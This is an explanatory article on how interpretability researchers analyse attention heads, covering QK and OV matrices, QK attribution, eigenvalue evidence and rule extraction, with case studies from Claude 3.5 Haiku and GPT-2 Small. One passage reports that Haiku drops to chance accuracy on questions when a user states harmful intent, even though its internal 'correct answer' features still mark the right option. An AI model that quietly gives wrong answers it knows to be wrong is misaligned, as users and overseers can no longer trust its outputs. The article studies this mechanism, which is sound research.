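# How to describe what attention and weight matrices compute when no single feature direction captures it

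## What can a computation depend on besides the presence of a feature?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It usually produces a list of features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that represent concepts such as "French text" or "a person's first name". Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that most current tools rely on learned features or on such directions. A list of features describes what is present at a given moment, but many steps inside a language model depend instead on relations, such as whether two words are the same, how many words lie between them, or whether one signal lets another through. The network's weights define these relations, which need not correspond to any single direction.

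### The residual stream and its features

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose "heads" move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at each position, so that vector is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score for every token that could come next.

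Much later work builds on the account of this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of very small models with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. They observed that every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the direct effect of the first on the second. They called this product a virtual weight, and it exists even when many layers lie in between. They also observed that the stream's individual coordinates, such as the 500th number in the vector, have no meaning of their own, because the model would behave exactly as before if someone rotated the whole stream and rotated every matrix that touches it to compensate.

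Researchers look for meaningful directions in a model's activations. In a linear representation, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. An early example comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The features can be complicated functions of the text, as long as the activation vector is a linear function of the features.

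A stream with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles, but a model has to represent far more features than that. Each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the five most important features when features were active most of the time, but stored more than five when each feature was usually absent. They did this by giving features directions that were not all at right angles, first in opposed pairs and then in other arrangements as features became rarer. This is called superposition, and it causes interference because one active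 feature looks like faint activity in several others. Networks without a nonlinear output step never used superposition, because that step filters out the faint activity.

Sparse dictionary methods try to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary directions whose numbers are not zero. People label each direction by reading the texts on which it is most active. A transcoder uses the same method to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so it stands in for a computation as well as describing a state.

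*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that both methods leave things out. The rebuilt activations contain errors, and a dictionary does not explain why its directions have the geometry they have. More important here, the paper notes that these methods decompose a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself. This gap matters for attention because a transcoder reads and writes at one position, so anything that passes between positions goes through attention heads. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a given prompt, at first treated where each head attended as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, because the crux of the computation was why a head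 attended where it did.

As of late 2026, researchers also disagree about whether MLPs need a dictionary at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons, which are in the late layers of the image model InceptionV1, and blamed flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools. Earlier work had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), arguing that the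 residual stream uses superposition but MLP neurons don't, because superposition everywhere would produce too much noise.

Whether a model needs few neurons depends on whether one counts their share or their number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a Qwen model chosen for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. Allowing the same increase in error, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So individual neurons may turn out to be readable, but there would still be a great many to read. Whether or not they are readable, a neuron's activity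 measures how much of something is present, just as a dictionary feature's activity does.

### One attention head, written out

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices. With three of them it computes a query for the position that is receiving information, and a key and a value for every position $j$ that might supply it:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

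The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, which models usually divide by a constant:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^T k_j$$

The softmax function turns the scores into an attention pattern, a set of positive shares that add up to one over position $i$ and the positions before it:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head averages the values with those shares and writes the result into the stream through its fourth matrix:

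$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

This is the form in which programmers implement attention, since it is fast. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework substitutes the first line into the others, and the queries, keys and values disappear:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K \, x_j = x_i^T W_{QK} \, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_{OV} \, x_j$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it copies or transforms from there.

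Both matrices are large but have low rank. In the small models of the 2021 study, the stream had 768 dimensions and each head typically worked in 64. The QK matrix of such a head is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because the head reduces each stream vector to 64 numbers before computing the score. On both the query side and the key side, a subspace of at least 704 dimensions therefore has no effect on the score.

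Only the products matter, because the separate factors are partly arbitrary. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $R$, replace $W_Q$ with $R W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ with $(R^{-1})^T W_K$. The new product is

$$(R W_Q)^T (R^{-1})^T W_K = W_Q^T R^T (R^T)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^T W_K$$

which is the old one. In the simplest case, someone doubles every query weight and halves every key weight, and no score changes on any text. So the twelfth entry of a query vector has no settled meaning. (Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, put a rotation between the two factors and so allow fewer choices of $R$.) The same freedom exists between $W_O$ and $W_V$.

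This split also separates the head's nonlinear part, the attention pattern, from a linear part that is easier to analyze. With the attention pattern held fixed, the head moves $W_{OV} x_j$ between positions in known proportions. The split can explain some mistakes. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV matrix makes an attended "keep" favor "mind" and "bay". The OV matrix's effect doesn't depend on whether "in" or "at" is attending, so the head must also favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

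### A rule that no sum can express

The score $x^T W_{QK} \, y$ is an example of a bilinear form, a function of two vectors that is linear in each one while the other stays fixed. Doubling the query vector doubles the score, and doubling both vectors quadruples it. Written out for any matrix $M$,

$$x^T M y = \sum_{a,b} M_{ab} \, x_a y_b$$

so each entry of $M$ is the strength of one interaction, between coordinate $a$ of the first vector and coordinate $b$ of the second. It has no terms that depend on one vector alone.

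The smallest interesting case has two possible tokens, with vectors $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$. The query is one of them, the key is one of them, and $M$ is the identity matrix. The score is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not:

| | key $e_1$ | key $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **query $e_1$** | 1 | 0 |
| **query $e_2$** | 0 | 1 |

No sum of a contribution from the query and a contribution from the key, $f(\text{query}) + g(\text{key})$, can reproduce this score, whatever functions $f$ and $g$ are. Under such a sum, the two matching cases total $f(e_1) + g(e_1) + f(e_2) + g(e_2)$. The two mismatching cases total $f(e_1) + g(e_2) + f(e_2) + g(e_1)$, which is the same four terms in another order. The two totals must therefore be equal, but the actual totals are 2 and 0. The best such sum, measured by squared error, predicts ½ in all four cases, so it doesn't distinguish matches from mismatches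 at all. Statisticians call the part that the sum leaves out an interaction.

If an attention head's scores had the form $f(\text{query}) + g(\text{key})$, the factor $e^{f}$ would appear in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancel, so the attention weights would depend only on the keys. Given the same earlier tokens, every query would attend to them in the same proportions. A head can attend differently for different queries only because part of its score depends on the query and key jointly and can't be written as such a sum.

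If we swap the columns of $M$ so that its ones are off the diagonal, the head scores mismatches instead of matches. This difference is entirely in the matrix, because the tokens and their vectors are unchanged, and a dictionary trained on those vectors would return the same features.

Trained heads do learn such rules. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave a single head a retrieval task in which each of 16 positions held a label and two hidden codes, strings of plus and minus ones. The query held only the codes of one target position, and the head had to find that position and report its label. They embedded the codes through one random map on the key side and another on the query side, so a matching pair of vectors had no built-in resemblance. The heads still reached 99% accuracy. To see how, they multiplied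 the weights out into a matrix $G$ whose entries give the interaction between each part of the query's codes and each part of the key's. When the head had enough dimensions, $G$ had a strong diagonal, which means the head compared each part with its counterpart, as the identity matrix does in the two-token case. With too few dimensions, entries appeared off the diagonal and parts of one code interacted with parts of the other, so superposition can affect relations as well as features.

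The best-known relation of this kind in language models is the one detected by the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in the 2021 study. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the position after it, and the induction head, in the second layer, matches its query, the current token, against those copies. The researchers tested this on random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow others couldn't help, and the heads attended to the right places. The heads respond to the match between the two occurrences, regardless of which token is repeated.

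Matching depends on the contents of two tokens, but a computation can also depend on the distance between them, which the same four-case sum can reveal. Suppose a head attends only to the previous position, with queries at positions 5 and 6 and keys at positions 4 and 5. The (query, key) pairs (5, 4) and (6, 5) score 1, while (5, 5) and (6, 4) score 0, so the totals are again 2 and 0. No feature of position 5 or position 4 alone represents "one step back". In the 2021 study, the one-layer models had a few heads that worked mostly by relative position, including one that attended to the present or previous token. Many newer models encode distance directly with rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

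A product of two signals also fails the test, and it can be computed at a single position. In gating, one signal is multiplied by another. If each signal is either off (0) or on (1), the output is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise, so the cases "both on" and "both off" total 1 while the two mixed cases total 0. Many current MLPs multiply two signals this way inside every neuron. A matrix can also contain several rules of any of these types, which is why some researchers try to split the weights into parts that each perform one computation.

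### When the answer becomes a feature

However, a relation can become a feature. A head that detects a match can write the result into the residual stream as a direction meaning "match", and a dictionary trained on later activations will find that direction.

The clearest case of this comes from Kamath and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The model answered yes when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and no when "yellow" was replaced with "red". A feature for plausible properties of things was active in the first prompt, and a feature for discordant statements was active in the second. These features were therefore enough to tell the two prompts apart.

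Both of those features received strong input from the word "banana", and in both prompts that input was a mixture of banana features and generic noun features. The mixture varied somewhat, but not in a way that explained why one prompt ended in "plausible" and the other in "discordant". The difference was in which heads carried the information. One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attended from the color to "banana" when the two fitted, and another set, the discordance heads, did so when they did not. Banana and yellow together raised the score of the first set and lowered that of the second, and banana and red did the reverse. The two sets of heads are much like the pair of two-by-two matrices above, which apply opposite rules to the same inputs.

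The researchers found no clear evidence for the procedure they expected, in which the model first recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the color in the question. The same heads also seemed to be involved when the researchers asked the model whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, they found no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first. It relied on features for numbers that go up in steps of 5, and checked whether the 5 in the question fitted. A "correct answer" feature is compatible with either procedure, but the two could fail on different questions.

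The two-token example shows that observing when an output direction is active doesn't always reveal what the computation depends on. Suppose a researcher collects text in which the query is always $e_1$. On that text, the rules "the query and key match" and "the key is $e_1$" always agree, so a direction representing either rule would be active in the same places. The rules differ only when the query is $e_2$, so the researcher has to examine the weights or test inputs with that query to tell them apart.

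The banana result comes from one model and a small number of prompts, and Kamath and colleagues call their account of these heads preliminary. It also partly supports the reply, because the rule they found, a positive interaction between yellow at one position and banana at another, can't be stated without features. Still, the case shows that the feature at the end of the process can be real, and useful to a monitor, without containing the rule that activated it.

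### How researchers test an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of explaining a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. Validation usually means interfering with the model. In an ablation, researchers remove a part, often by setting its activity to zero, and see what changes. In steering, they increase or decrease the activity along a chosen direction and see whether the behavior changes as the explanation predicts. Researchers use these tests to check whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs and does not merely predict the same output. For the banana prompt, Kamath and colleagues reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance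 heads attended more, and the answer flipped from yes to no. This is stronger evidence than the changed answer alone, because the intermediate steps also changed in the predicted direction.

Such tests need a comparison, because a large enough change anywhere in a model will disturb it. When Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of two keys that carried the hidden codes, all of the head's attention moved from the original position to the new one. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less of it. Some objects are hard to ablate because they don't appear in the activations. A path that runs through two heads in succession, for example, exists only as a product of weights. To remove such paths, Elhage and colleagues had to run their model repeatedly with its attention patterns held fixed, feeding in saved head outputs from earlier runs. The paths contributed little in their two-layer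 model.

A test that shows no effect is harder to interpret. In another experiment, on a prompt where Haiku repeats a name it has seen earlier, Kamath and colleagues had to steer on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to change the result. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers make up for it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. Removing a single head can have no visible effect even when that head takes part in the computation.

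## Why did an attention head look at this word and not another?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's first attribution graph for this prompt had a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" straight to the output "Sally". This showed that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. The graph left this out because Anthropic had held the attention patterns fixed, to keep every effect of one feature on another linear. To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues added QK attribution, which breaks an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and head loadings, which record how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

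### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Such a dictionary rewrites the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + \beta + \epsilon_i$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how active that feature is at position $i$, $\beta$ is a bias vector that is the same at every position, and $\epsilon_i$ is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. The next step is to substitute this for both vectors in the score $s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiply out. Each side has three kinds of term, so the product has nine groups. The most informative one is

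$$\sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\, \left(d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_c\right)$$

Three further groups involve the bias but no error, and the remaining five involve the error. All the groups together add up to the score. Many models rescale the stream vector before a head reads it, and the method replaces that step with a linear approximation. The researchers then sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

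The number in brackets depends only on the weights and the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same expansion and treats these numbers as potentials. A pair with a large potential contributes nothing on a text where either feature is inactive.

A second prompt about aunts shows what the pairs add to a plain list of features. When "Aunt Mary" appears again after "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku predicts "Sue". The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Kamath and colleagues found. Each cell is the product of the query feature's activity, the key feature's activity and the pair's potential.

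| | key: "token after Mary" (activity 1.5) | key: "name of aunt or uncle" (activity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **query: "Mary" (activity 2)** | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| **query: "name of aunt or uncle" (activity 1)** | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The four cells total 4.7. If the bias terms add 0.5 and the error terms subtract 0.2, the score is 5.0. Deleting "Mary" from the query lowers the total by 3.4, and deleting "token after Mary" from the key lowers it by 2.7. Deleting both lowers it by 3.1 rather than 6.1, the sum of the two drops, because each deletion removes the same shared contribution of 3.0. Dividing the score among individual features therefore requires an arbitrary decision about how to split that contribution.

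In the real prompt, too, the two matching pairs were strong and the cross terms were weak, so no single pair of query and key directions could reproduce the scores. Several other pairs also contributed. For example, the query-side bias interacted with general name features on the key side, so these heads attend more to names whatever the query contains. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

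Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote down the sum over pairs before the Anthropic work, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They did so for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In a sentence where "WebM" occurs twice, they looked at an induction head that attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest contributions to the sum came from pairing a "Web" feature in the query with a "previous token was Web" feature in the key. An earlier head had written the second feature, mostly by attending one position back.

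With thousands of features on each side, though, the sum has millions of terms. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) tested how many of them matter. They trained one dictionary of 2,400 features for the queries and another for the keys in three layers of GPT-2 Small. They trained the dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the scores, because much of the variation in scores is among low ones that the softmax reduces to almost zero. They then learned a mask that removed feature pairs while preserving the pattern. Of about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head in a layer, between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, and the model performed almost as well with the reconstructed patterns as with its own.

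Much of that reduction of more than 99.9% comes from features that never became active. These made up 80 to 95% of each dictionary, so only between 170,000 and 2.8 million combinations could contribute. Wynroe and Sharkey also found many of the remaining pairs hard to interpret. Still, the result suggests that a head's pattern depends on far fewer pairs than the formula allows.

### Finding the heads that mattered

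Explaining a head's score is of little use if the head played no part in the prediction. To find the heads that did, Kamath and colleagues split each edge of the attribution graph by head. If a source feature $s$ at position $j$ influences a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\, \left(d_t^T\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\right) A_{ij}^{h}$$

This quantity, the head's loading, is large when the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV matrix maps the source direction to a vector along the target direction. A researcher can use the loading to identify which head and which two positions to examine with QK attribution.

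The formula works only because the two features are in adjacent layers. In the earlier graphs, an edge could span many layers, and at each layer information could pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options per layer and $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion, across ten layers, not counting the positions where the information might stop on the way. Having a dictionary at every layer avoids this because each edge then crosses at most one attention layer.

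Kamath and colleagues tried three kinds of checkpoint. With two of them, sparse autoencoders on each attention layer's output and multi-token transcoders (which replace the attention layers themselves), errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph. The team therefore chose the third kind, autoencoders for the residual stream. With these, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an attribution that passes through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied.

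### From "Aunt Sally" to withheld answers

For "Aunt Sally", the loadings identified a small set of heads that moved "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores were raised by names of any kind and by names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The test left the heads' OV input unchanged, so they could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

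A different group of heads had already put the aunt information on "Sally". Their scores came mostly from interactions between "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". If a text contains several titles, a first name should attend to the nearest one, but Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these feature pairs don't explain how it would.

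An experiment with opposites gave a similar result. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). When the researchers inhibited "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads, the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a comparable case in a model with sparse attention. Five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from "large" to the answer "small", and features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys.

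The multiple-choice question asked when World War II ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A fairly small group of heads carried the letter B to the answer. On the key side, they responded to "correct answer" features, which were active on the tokens of option B. Part of this response came from the query-side bias, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer strengthened that tendency. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, and the model's answers supported this explanation. The attribution shows how the model found the option it had marked as correct. It doesn't show how the model used historical knowledge to mark 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

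Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) took the same heads beyond a single prompt. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each and paired every question with a statement that the user meant to do harm. Haiku answered all of them correctly without the statement and 48.1% with it, about what guessing would give. They considered three explanations:

- The model might no longer have represented the right answer as right. However, "correct answer" features were still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases.
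- Something after the attention layers might have reversed the choice. But the heads themselves had stopped attending reliably to the correct option.
- Features connected with refusal might have interfered with the attention scores, and this is what QK attribution showed.

One query-side feature, which Anthropic labeled "refuse and redirect", had a strong negative interaction with key-side features for harmful phrases. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible. So it added a separate negative contribution to the attention score without canceling the signal for correctness. Steering against this feature brought accuracy back to 93%, and steering only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

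The evidence is weaker for the key half of the explanation than for the query half. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, as the explanation predicts, but removing it from the correct option did not reliably help. Anthropic suspects that other harm-related features are involved, and it found that error terms also interacted with the refusal feature.

### Heads that check whether yellow fits banana

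In most of these cases, one can still describe the key by a feature the head attends to, such as "correct answer". The concordance and discordance heads from the banana prompt respond instead to whether two tokens agree, and neither token has that property by itself.

Besides steering the color features in the queries, the researchers intervened on the heads' outputs. Scaling up the output of even one concordance or discordance head flipped the answer, and using several heads strengthened the effect. Turning a no into a yes through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning a yes into a no through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and that a yes requires every check to pass, while one clear mismatch is enough for a no. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone.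 This explanation remains a guess, since a model biased towards no would show the same asymmetry.

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV matrix turns features of the banana into a "plausible property" feature, while a discordance head's OV matrix turns them into a "discordant statement" feature. Later layers convert these features into "correct" or "incorrect".

All of this depends on the dictionary's features and their labels, but one piece of evidence does not. Take an eigenvector $v$ of the QK matrix, a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, so that $W_{QK}\, v = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is real,

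$$v^T W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\, |v|^2$$

If the query and the key both contain $v$, this shared component raises the score when the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive and lowers it when $\lambda$ is negative. The eigenvalues were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. The calculation uses no features, so mislabeled features can't explain this result.

The signs of the eigenvalues are coarse evidence. They show whether similarity tends to raise or lower a head's attention scores, but not whether the head compares colors, numbers or something else. Matrices with different eigenvalues can also produce the same attention pattern. In the two-token example of the previous section, the matrix that scores mismatches has eigenvalues 1 and −1, while the identity matrix multiplied by −1 has −1 twice. For any query, their scores differ only by a constant,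 which the softmax cancels, so the attention patterns are identical. Eigenvalues are therefore best used as they were here, to add support to an account already backed by interventions.

### A high score is not enough

A head's attention to a word depends on how the word's score compares with the others. If "banana" scores 5 and the only other word scores 3, "banana" receives $e^5/(e^5 + e^3)$, or 88% of the attention. If both scores rise by 10, it still receives 88%. The largest pair in an attribution may therefore add the same amount to every word's score and have no influence on where the head attends.

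Some of the nine groups of terms cannot affect which word the head attends to. Leaving aside rescaling and positional rotation, every term that contains the key side's bias is the same for all keys and cancels in the softmax. Feature pairs may or may not affect it, since a key feature can be active on many tokens or on just one. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter, so someone has to look through them by hand.

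*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) defines importance in a way that accounts for competition between tokens. Its method, ACC++, identifies which contributions a head would have to lose for its share of attention to a chosen token to fall below a threshold. It first uses the singular value decomposition to split the QK matrix into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. Each output of an earlier component along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The method estimates how much each signal affects the attention share, removes the most important one, recomputes the share, and repeats until the share drops below the threshold. A signal that raises all scores equally doesn't change the share, so it never ranks highly.

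This makes explanations much smaller. An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation of the softmax and a looser definition of signals. On a task where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", it traced an average of 7,086 connections per prompt in Google's Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ traced an average of 215. ACC++ doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, so its signals come without labels. When Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals and tested the descriptions on fresh examples, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models they tried.

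### From one prompt to a rule

A QK attribution covers one head, two positions and one text, and even a small change to the text can alter it. In the task with Mary and John, the answer is "Mary" whichever name comes first. Ge and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small used the same heads for both orders but completely different features. The heads relied on a feature for the name after "and" when "Mary" was in that position, and on one for the likely main topic of the text when "Mary" came first. Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2's circuits for this task fell into groups that depended heavily on the order of the names.

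Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that hold across texts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small and described each resulting output feature by the input features that switch it on or off. The effect of a key feature depends on two numbers computed from the weights. Its attention score with a query feature indicates how strongly it attracts attention, and its value score indicates how much it promotes the output feature once attended to. This leads to three kinds of rule.

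A skip-gram rule applies when a key feature both attracts attention and promotes the output. For instance, one first-layer feature activates on "then" if "If" occurred earlier.

In an absence rule, a second key feature attracts attention but does not promote the output. For example, another first-layer feature is active on the "com" at the end of a web address, where "com" attends back to "://". If "twitter" is also present, it has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but a value score of about zero. The feature then becomes inactive, mainly because "://" has lost attention to "twitter". Features are usually labeled from lists of their most active examples, which are unlikely to reveal such a rule because the feature is inactive in the texts that would show it.

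Counting rules arise when attention spreads over many tokens. Suppose each occurrence of a word gets the same attention score as one neutral token at the start of the text. The word's total share of attention is then 1/2 after one occurrence, 2/3 after two and 3/4 after three, so the head's output grows with the count. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tended to be more active the more often "games" had appeared.

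The input dictionary has 24,576 features, so they had to search more than 600 million possible pairs to extract the rules. For each output feature, they kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how sensitive the output feature was to each pair on a small set of texts. A set of rules predicts that the output feature is active if at least one of its pairs is present.

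Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The ranking by sensitivity identified more of the active cases with fewer rules but produced more false positives. Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules described them less well. Absence rules were common, affecting more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. When the researchers inserted the distracting word into texts that contained the skip-gram, the feature's activity fell, and fell further with each added copy. They found only a few examples of counting rules.

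Friedman and colleagues' test was generous. It compared the texts on which a feature was most active with random texts on which it was inactive. Random texts rarely contain near misses, so a rule that is too broad, such as one for web addresses that ignores "twitter", can score well. The rules also rest on the assumptions that one feature per token determines the result and that the features that attract attention are the same ones that promote the output. An induction head violates the second assumption because it finds a token by what came before it and then copies the token itself.

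Attributions that look consistent across several examples also don't guarantee a rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head in Haiku that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its attributions fitted every year from 1000 to 1999, but the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

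## Can the rule that matches two words be found in the geometry of queries and keys?

One attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to the item that doesn't belong. When "Europe" follows a list of countries, the head attends from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues found this head with HeadVis, a tool for viewing where a head attends across many texts. To test their guess, they generated 185 sentences that listed five cities, one of them foreign, and ended with "are all cities in" and the name of a country. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

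Being foreign is a property of the pair, since Lyon is foreign to Italy but not to France. The model could still have turned it into a feature, by marking the odd city while reading the list and then looking for that mark. To see whether the head compares the two words itself, the researchers computed its query vector for each country in the text "The country X" and its key vector for each city in "The city X is well known". These texts contain no list, so there was no odd city to mark. They subtracted the average country query and the average city key, and measured the angles between what remained. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposed.)

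Suppose France, Italy, Lyon and Rome had these average values. The two matching pairs would total −0.94 and the two mismatched pairs 0.02. If each score were a country's contribution plus a city's contribution, the two totals would be equal, so the scores can't be sums of this kind. The values also show that the head works by suppression. It leaves the foreign city's score roughly unchanged and lowers the other four, so the softmax gives the foreign city a larger share of the attention. If four cities score −2 and the fifth scores 0, the fifth receives $1/(1 + 4e^{-2})$, or 65% of the attention.

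In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17, but the head's query and key weights reverse the sign. Someone who looked only at the similarity between feature directions would wrongly predict that the country attends to its own cities.

The head follows the rule much less closely on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to "a" fell from 0.87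 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, which is well above the figure for Zambia, as the rule predicts, but far below 0.87, so something else about Ivory Coast probably adds to the score. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

### What other heads match on

Another of Haiku's heads matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV matrix then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head's would. Only the QK side differs, since ordinary induction heads match identical tokens. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, and the first item of one list with the first item of another. The heads in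 early layers more often match identical tokens.

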